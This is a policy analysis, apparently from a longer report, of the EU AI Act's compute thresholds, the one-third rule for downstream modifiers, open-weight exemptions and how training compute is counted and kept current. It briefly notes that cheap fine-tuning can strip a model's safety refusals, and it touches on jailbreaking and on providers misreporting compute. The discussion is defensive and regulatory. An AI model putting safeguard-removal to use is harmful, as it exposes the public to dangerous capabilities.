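The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the AI Act has a chapter on these models. A firm that builds a screening assistant on another developer's model depends on that developer for the information it needs to understand the model and meet its own duties. Developers also often train on copyrighted material, and the most advanced models may pose risks that spread through every product built on them.

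All providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP) must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after fines became possible, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

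### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other products. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, in which a model learns from raw material without human labels, but only as an example.

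Like paragraph 25 of the Geneva text, the definition depends on capability, so a developer can't avoid it by describing a general model as a writing aid. It applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers a model whether customers download it or use it over the internet. It excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release.

In Article 3(63), "significant", "competently" and "wide" are all matters of degree, so a start-up whose model writes emails, translates menus and fixes simple code can't tell from the definition whether it has to comply.

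### A line at 10^23

The Commission thought it unfeasible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform, so its guidelines give an indicative criterion based on training compute and outputs. A model meets it if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as speech or text, including code), or images or video from text.

Many small companies could manage 10^23 FLOP, which under the guidelines' assumptions takes about 56,000 hours on one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, or four days on 600 of them.

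The number comes from the Act's preamble, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so one compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for each. The Commission included language because it lets models communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater degree than any other kind of output.

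Under the Commission's criterion, a model trained on a broad range of web text with 10^24 FLOP counts as a general-purpose model, while a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP that handles only a few tasks does not. A model that used 10^24 FLOP to learn to transcribe speech meets both parts of the criterion, since it used enough compute and produces text, but the Commission doesn't consider it general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Conversely, a model below the compute threshold can count if it is unusually capable.

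In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed a much lower draft figure of 10^22 FLOP, which the Office considered typical for models with a billion parameters. Several of the models behind that estimate came from universities and non-profit research groups. The Commission later removed these because it decided they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Seven of the eight models in the final list used about 10^23 FLOP or more.

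Raising the threshold spared academic groups a good deal of paperwork. But a model's abilities don't depend on whether a university or a company trained it, so the new threshold partly reflects whom the Commission wanted to regulate. It also fits the preamble loosely. One model on the Commission's list has 3.8 billion parameters but took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it, because its developer trained it on far more data. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the threshold on 30 July 2026.

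### One model from pre-training onwards

A duty to document a model is of little use until someone decides which model it covers. Developers update models after release, and customers fine-tune them by training them further on their own data. Hobbyists merge the parameters of two models into one, and some products route each question to whichever of several models seems best suited.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues compare a modified model to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank. They see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. Storing a model in another file format or running it on other chips clearly doesn't make it new. Better prompts and extra tools change the system around the model but not the model itself.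 Fine-tuning does change the model, and so does quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory.

For the Commission, whether a changed model is a new one depends on who changes it. For the original developer, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. Anything the developer later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, both before and after release.

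The draft treated some large modifications by the original developer as new models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the final version applies a compute threshold only to modifications by other companies.

Under this broad view, a developer can't escape its obligations by renaming a model, and it doesn't have to start over with each monthly update. It must keep the documentation current and, in the stricter tier, keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use.

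One drawback is that a single "model" can include versions that behave quite differently. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) discusses a similar problem with fine-tuned models inside high-risk systems. Testing one checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, does not show how the next version will behave after retraining. The paper therefore interprets the accuracy that a provider must declare for a retrained system as a property of the training recipe.

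The other drawback is that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before 2 August 2025, and the guidelines extend this grace period to such a model's entire life cycle. A developer that released a model in July 2025 could therefore keep improving it for two years, even under a new product name, before the duties applied. It would lose the grace period only if it started again with a new pre-training run.

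The guidelines deal with merging only by adding up the compute that went into all the combined parameters. They don't mention routing. Presumably each model behind a router counts separately, in which case the combination is an AI system and has no model duties of its own.

### One third of the original compute

A downstream modifier is a company that changes another company's model. Under the guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

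Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it uses more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the original compute. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP, or 26 percent, does not become a provider. If it had used slightly more than that to train a new model, the Act would have presumed that the model posed systemic risk.

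The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on a million extra documents takes a hundred times as much compute as training a four-billion-parameter model on them. For a model of fixed size, the amount of training data determines whether a modification crosses the threshold, and the modifier in the example would need more than five trillion new tokens. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission therefore expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

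Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, a third of the relevant legal threshold applies instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

| Original training compute | Line if the modifier knows the figure | Line if it can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
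| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Oddly, under the fallback, the company that uses 10^25 FLOP to modify the largest model in the table counts as a provider only if the developer keeps the original figure secret. In the second row, the threshold is about ninety times lower when the figure is secret. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, but developers have no reason to disclose it.

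A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the stricter tier's duties.

The final guidelines also dropped a second trigger from the draft, which would have put a modifier in the stricter tier if the original training and the modification together used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the final guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider, and the combined total counts, when the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification is only 22 percent of the original, so on the compute criteria neither company has to assess systemic risk. The gap is narrow,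 because it arises only when the original used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute.

It may be unclear who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its parameters. The Commission suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so a customer's fine-tuning could count as the developer's modification.

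### Cheap changes with large effects

The one-third rule measures how much training somebody did, but how the model changes depends heavily on what the training was for. Developers teach their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about making a pathogen more infectious. Researchers have repeatedly found that brief fine-tuning on a small set of examples can remove these refusals, while the dangerous knowledge stays in the model.

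Training the 400-billion-parameter model on ten thousand examples of a thousand tokens each, or ten million tokens in total, takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The one-third threshold is roughly 500,000 times higher.

As Pacchiardi and colleagues stress, adding abilities to a model is harder than removing them. But companies fine-tune models on legal documents or medical records because it improves them at a small fraction of the original cost, and somebody with the right data could do the same for a dangerous speciality. Even in April 2025, it was bold of the AI Office to assume in its draft that no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk.

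The rule has a decent defence. The Commission justifies the line partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals, and the provider is much better placed to study them than a student who fine-tunes a model overnight. A line low enough to cover that student would also cover thousands of people who only want a model to write in Catalan or answer questions about tax forms.

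The defence works less well when the original model is below the stricter tier, because nobody then has a duty to assess systemic risk. It also does not cover people who strip the safeguards on purpose. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could fall back on its general test, under which a significant change in systemic risk is enough, but it would first have to learn of the change.

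Another approach is to classify modifications by kind. Sun and colleagues describe a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as substantial. This reflects the danger of a change better, but someone still has to decide which fine-tuning is minor, and much harmless work uses reinforcement learning.

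A legislator could also put more of the burden on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring developers to prevent fine-tuning above a set amount of compute, or to refuse access to customers who have modified a model in breach of their obligations. A developer can do either only while the model runs on computers the developer controls.

### Measuring a change by behaviour

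Pacchiardi and colleagues start from the idea that a modified model may count as new if it behaves differently enough. To find out whether it does, they propose either testing the model before and after the change or predicting the difference from facts about the modification, such as its cost.

For the direct test, they prefer to compare capability profiles. An evaluator scores both versions in four broad cognitive areas and adds up the differences. If the original scores 5, 4, 3 and 3 and the modified version scores 5, 5, 3 and 2, the distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The modified version would count as a new model if the distance exceeded a set threshold.

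An evaluator could instead compare the two versions' answers to individual questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the study corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With 90 percent observed agreement and 70 percent expected agreement, the similarity is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected from unrelated models.

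The profiles show broad changes better, but they can miss a model that has improved at only a few tasks. Comparing answers finds narrow changes, provided the evaluator has chosen questions in the right area.

Neither method includes a threshold, which the authors regard as a policy choice. A more serious problem for safety is that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change while its capabilities stay the same. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests might have the same capability profile as before. The authors suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it to future work.

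Predicting the change from what went into it would be quicker, and the one-third rule essentially does this. The study considers money, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration as possible proxies, and concludes that none can be relied on without experiments. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added parameters and need far less compute than retraining the whole model, while quantisation changes a model without any training data. The study proposes that researchers apply each common method at several strengths, measure the resulting profiles, and check whether the proxy predicts them. The Commission based its one-third figure on an expectation about large modifications and cited no such experiments.

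The Act's existing test for high-risk systems doesn't settle when a changed general-purpose model counts as a new one. The test treats a change as substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and the change either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no intended purpose, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model.

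They consider behavioural tests moderately burdensome. The burden may be manageable for small models, since *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that a full audit of training recipes like its own took minutes to hours of compute, and that access mattered more than compute. But a company can estimate its compute before it starts modifying a model, whereas it can run a behavioural test only afterwards. A regulator might therefore keep the compute threshold and also require a short test of refusals before anyone publishes a modified version of a model with systemic risk. Companies would probably comply, but people who deliberately remove safeguards would not.

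### Once the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The Act exempts many of these open releases from some of its rules. Their providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because open weights reveal little about the data. The exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk.

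To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A provider does not qualify if its licence allows only research or requires special permission above a certain number of users, or if it charges for access or offers the model only on a website that carries paid advertisements. But the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

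The developer that releases the model is its provider, not a website that only hosts the files. The developer remains the provider when other people copy the model or modify it below the one-third threshold.

A developer can avoid becoming a model's provider by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a Belgian company then builds a product on the model and sells it in the EU, the Belgian company becomes the model's provider and would have to document training it did not carry out. It probably couldn't claim the open-source exemptions either, since a licence that excludes the EU doesn't allow free use.

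The division of duties is weakest for a powerful open model after someone removes its safeguards. The original developer must assess and reduce the systemic risk throughout the model's life, but can't update or withdraw copies on other people's computers. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall wouldn't reach those copies either. The person who removed the safeguards used too little compute to count as a provider. The developer's assessment therefore matters most before release, when it can still decide to keep the weights private.

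## Setting a training-compute threshold and keeping it current

Under the EU AI Act, whether a developer has to assess a model's systemic risk depends mostly on whether training used more than 10^25 FLOP. American lawmakers have preferred a threshold of 10^26. Either threshold is useful only if developers know which operations to count, and both become outdated as models grow.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

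Tests need a finished model, but developers can estimate training compute in advance because they have to reserve chips and money before a large run starts.

Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites data on 231 language models, in which those trained with more operations were generally better at predicting the next word of a text. The link is weaker for the skills that people care about. A regulator can use compute to roughly estimate a model's average score across many tests, but not to reliably predict how well it will do at a single task, such as finding flaws in banking software.

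A high threshold also spares universities and small companies without a special exemption, because training an advanced model costs millions of dollars. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, because compute doesn't measure how harmful a model is. As with the Geneva definition, a rule that covers too much does less damage when the duties it imposes are light.

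### Estimating compute from the size of the model

For a typical language model, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

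Meta trained the largest model in its Llama 3.1 family, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The smallest model in the family has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

The large model's training compute is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below 10^26. The small one meets the Commission's 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model, but Meta would have needed about 14 times as much compute to bring it into the stricter systemic-risk tier.

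The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion parameters for any one token. The right value for N is 32 billion, which gives about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who used the full trillion would get 9 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far over the EU's threshold.

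### Estimating compute from chips and hours

A developer can also work from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If a company runs 16,000 of them for 70 days at 40 percent utilisation, the total is again about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

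This method works for any kind of model, but its result depends heavily on utilisation. The same chips would perform 2.9 × 10^25 operations in 70 days at 30 percent utilisation and 4.8 × 10^25 at 50 percent. An outsider can find out roughly how many chips a company owns, but only the company (and perhaps its cloud provider) knows what utilisation it achieved.

### The American and European thresholds

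President Biden's 2023 executive order set its main threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Companies training models above it had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected their models' parameters, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots but may help someone design a pathogen.

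A lower threshold for one kind of data is a sensible way to make compute a better proxy for risk. But the word "primarily" made the biological threshold easy to evade. A developer could have raised the threshold for its model a thousandfold by adding enough ordinary text to make up most of the training data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could test this.

In California, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The final version added a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill. The law California passed in 2025 kept the 10^26 threshold but imposed lighter duties.

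| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, evaluations, incident reports, security | In force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Safety duties before and after training | Vetoed |
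| California's 2025 law | 10^26 | Published transparency reports and incident reports, with more duties for companies with high revenue | In force |

The EU therefore attaches heavier duties to a threshold that is one-tenth of California's. As a result, the 405-billion-parameter model falls in the EU's stricter tier but isn't covered by California's frontier law.

### Which operations count

Developers use chips for much more than the main training run, so a drafter has to decide which of these operations belong in the total. The European Commission starts from the broad principle that a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions. Suppose a company's records show the following:

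| Activity | FLOP | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, most of it discarded | 1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Experiments that only taught the staff better methods | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests | 5 × 10^23 | No |
| An auxiliary model that scored answers during training | 3 × 10^23 | No |

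The company has used 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, but only 1.05 × 10^25 counts, which puts the model just over the threshold. Excluding the compute used for safety tests is wise, since a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

The rules for synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training) are more complicated. If the company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the operations for all 100, because it needed the other 90 to find the ten. If the experiment fails and it throws everything away, it counts none of them. It also doesn't have to count operations that produced publicly accessible data, since nobody may be able to tell that data apart from the rest of the internet. If the company in the example published its synthetic data, its total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold. However, many companies would rather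 do the paperwork than give the data to their competitors.

The Commission also excludes the compute used to train a stronger model that the new model learns from by distillation. Erben and colleagues would count all compute that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameter updates and allow exclusions only under clear criteria. They concede that any definition gives developers an incentive to design training methods that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

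The Commission counts compute more narrowly for models outside the stricter tier, including only the operations that directly update the parameters. A single model can therefore have one total for the 10^23 criterion and a higher one for the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. Chips perform low-precision operations faster, so an estimate based on hardware has to use the chip's peak speed at the precision used in the training run. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, whereas the American order also covered operations on whole numbers. If a future training method relied on whole-number operations, it would be unclear whether they counted toward the European threshold.

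The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. This margin is reasonable before a training run, but it means a model over the 10^25 threshold can be reported as under it. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25. Any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24 could belong to a model over the threshold, so the Commission has good reason to look at how providers in that range made their estimates.

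### When the developer has to give notice

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

A company that expects to stay below the threshold still has to keep counting compute, because later work on the model adds to the same total. If a company plans a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations and a year later adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the company has to notify.

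Early notice gives officials time to prepare, but they learn little about the risk because the model doesn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues suggest notice in stages, which seems better than a single deadline. The developer would send a short notice when it commits the chips, typically three to four weeks before training, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final. The first notice would need little more than the number and type of chips, the planned duration and the model's basic design.

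### Arguing against the presumption

The EU presumes that a model above the threshold is among the most capable, but its provider can dispute this when it notifies the Commission. The provider must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test results. It can't avoid the stricter duties by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as managing a risk that still exists. Those duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments.

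This procedure partly corrects an outdated threshold. The Act compares a model with "the most advanced models", which the Commission takes to mean a level that changes over time. Suppose a company released a model in 2026 that used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and performed about as well as the best models of 2024. The company would have a good case for taking the model out of the tier. If the Commission agreed, the company would have to notify it again after any substantial change in the facts, such as further training that greatly improved the model.

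The drawback is that officials have to decide each case separately. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to start, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Reviewing models that raise little concern leaves them less time for those that need scrutiny. California's law has no such procedure, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it is less capable than expected.

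### Who checks the figure

Providers report the figures themselves. Suppose the company with 16,000 chips wants to stay below 10^25 and reports 10 percent utilisation instead of 40. Its hardware estimate falls from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 9.6 × 10^24. The formula based on parameters and tokens would still give 3.8 × 10^25, and an official would notice the difference. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates for this reason.

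A company determined to cheat could falsify both. To match its false utilisation figure, it would have to claim that it trained the model on about 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. An official might then notice that the model performs far better than others with the same reported compute. That would justify asking questions, but it wouldn't prove cheating, because an honest developer with better methods would produce the same result.

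It is harder to find a training run that a developer hasn't declared at all. Erben and colleagues propose a database of large computing clusters and protection for employees who report violations. They would also consider requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, but found it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to demand this or to see the companies' records.

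These gaps remained in November 2026. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute use and test results (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission can demand information and fine a company that withholds it, which should deter most large firms, but its staff also need the skills to recognise false figures.

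### How 10^25 became too low

The EU's negotiators apparently chose the threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023 to cover models that matched the best at the time. But the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, today's largest training run will be about 1 percent of the size of the largest one three years from now.

The EU's code of practice, which describes how providers can meet their duties, was drafted on the assumption that 5 to 15 companies would be in the stricter tier. The number of models now above the threshold is hard to establish because the available reports of the best-known public count, kept by the research group Epoch AI, conflict. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, gave the count for April 2026 as 12, but its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put it at more than 30. More than 18 models are unlikely to have crossed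 the threshold in about a month, so one figure is probably wrong, or the two cover different kinds of model.

The drafters could still be right about the number of companies even if the higher count of models is correct, since ten companies could easily have released thirty models. But the number of models affects the workload, because providers have to assess each one.

The dispute over an update began well before these counts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. They would have had that motive even if the threshold were up to date. But independent experts also supported a revision, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wanted a rebuttal mechanism to go with it. The Commission planned to brief the member states that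 September.

In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). By 9 April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). No announcement of a new figure has surfaced since, so the 10^25 threshold apparently still applies.

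Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It does this by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. The words "when necessary" leave the timing largely to the Commission.

### Should the number go up or down?

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They thought regulators should use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the largest runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only about a year and a half of growth, and the Commission would then face the same dispute again.

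There is also a serious argument for lowering the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose training a model that can give useful help with a cyberattack takes 10^25 FLOP this year and 3 × 10^24 next year. A threshold meant to cover that ability would have to fall, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models would have to rise.

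The drafter therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. The EU AI Act mostly answers this, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and tells the Commission to follow the state of the art. On that reading, the threshold should rise as models advance. The models that a higher threshold exempts would be as capable as before, but society may have adapted to them by then, for instance by using newer models to find and fix flaws that older ones could exploit. Whether it has adapted enough has to be judged separately, because training compute doesn't measure it.

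### Fixed, reviewed and relative thresholds

A legislator can set a fixed compute threshold in law, require officials to review the threshold at set times, or define it as a share of the largest known training run. The table compares these options, assuming that the largest run uses 10^26 FLOP at the start and grows 4.5-fold each year. For the second option, it assumes that officials reset the threshold to a tenth of the largest run every two years.

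| Year | Largest run | Fixed | Reviewed every two years | Always a tenth of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

The fixed threshold is the easiest to plan around, but after three years it is about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training run and covers a great many ordinary models.

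A relative threshold stays near the frontier without any official having to update it. Its main problem is that companies often keep their compute secret, so the regulator may not know how large the largest run was, and smaller developers certainly won't. One exceptionally large run could also exempt every other company. If a company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP in year 2, the threshold would jump from 2 × 10^26 to 10^27, although the other companies' models would be no safer than before. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the overall trend in large runs instead, which would reduce the influence of any one company.

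A relative threshold is also adequate only if models well below the frontier are not dangerous. If every model trained with at least a hundredth as much compute as the largest could help someone build a biological weapon, a threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute would still exempt most of them.

SB 1047's condition that training cost more than $100 million would have been another kind of automatic adjustment. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million at first and the price of computing then halved, a developer would have to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill covered its model. This ties the threshold to the price of computing rather than to the size of rival models, but it invites disputes over what the computing cost, particularly when a company owns its chips.

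A 2024 draft law by Chinese legal scholars names no figure and refers only to models that reach "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use. That wording is easy to keep current, but developers can't tell from the law whether they have to comply.

Regular review avoids most of these faults if the reviews actually happen. Erben and colleagues want two reviews a year, which looks optimistic given that the Commission had discussed a single change for at least nine months without committing to it. California requires its technology department to recommend changes to the definition once a year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

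An annual threshold based on the published trend would probably work better than either. The regulator could announce it each January and apply it only to training runs that start afterwards, so that companies know their duties before they reserve chips. If the regulator missed the deadline, a preset increase written into the law could apply until it acted, though this would be risky in a year when small models had become unexpectedly dangerous.

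## How capable models fall below a training-compute threshold

A regulator could update its compute threshold every year and still miss capable models, because training compute is only one source of capability. Developers also improve their methods and data, use only part of a model for each token, train models on the outputs of stronger ones, and run finished models for longer. A specialised model may need little training compute in the first place. Most developers do these things to save money or get better results, so capable models usually fall below a threshold without any intent to evade it. Developers could use the same techniques for evasion if a rule were burdensome enough to be worth avoiding.

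### Better methods and data

Each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although cleaner and better-chosen training data may account for much of it.

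Estimates of the speed vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the saving at two- to sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share the same methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

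That figure depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of four, and using only Llama 3.1 gives twenty. The full range is from one, which would mean no progress, to fifty. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author, later gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He admitted that his answer might change from day to day.

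A drafter should care most about how fast other developers catch up after someone has reached a capability. Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) measured this by tracking how the smallest training run to reach each benchmark score shrank over time. The compute required fell 16-fold a year by the median and about 60-fold by a weighted average. Catching up is easier because followers know the capability is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. But the results for individual score levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks. Overall, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

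The time it takes a capability to fall below the EU's threshold follows from the rate:

years = ln(original compute / 10^25) / ln(yearly factor)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | If it first took 10^26 FLOP | If it first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate, pre-training only) | 25 months | 43 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 26 months |
| 10-fold (Ho's 2026 guess) | 12 months | 20 months |
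| 16-fold (Scher's median) | 10 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold (Scher's weighted average) | 7 months | 11 months |

*The Closing Window* (2026) extends this trend and concludes that compute rules would probably become unworkable once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100 chip running for a year at 40 percent utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would need no more than the chip's yearly output in a little under four years.

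It could easily take longer, because small developers may benefit less from the savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to the Transformer design and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more at larger scale. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, much of the measured progress has gone to companies with large clusters. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, so this is weak evidence about models near a legal threshold.

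### Sparse models

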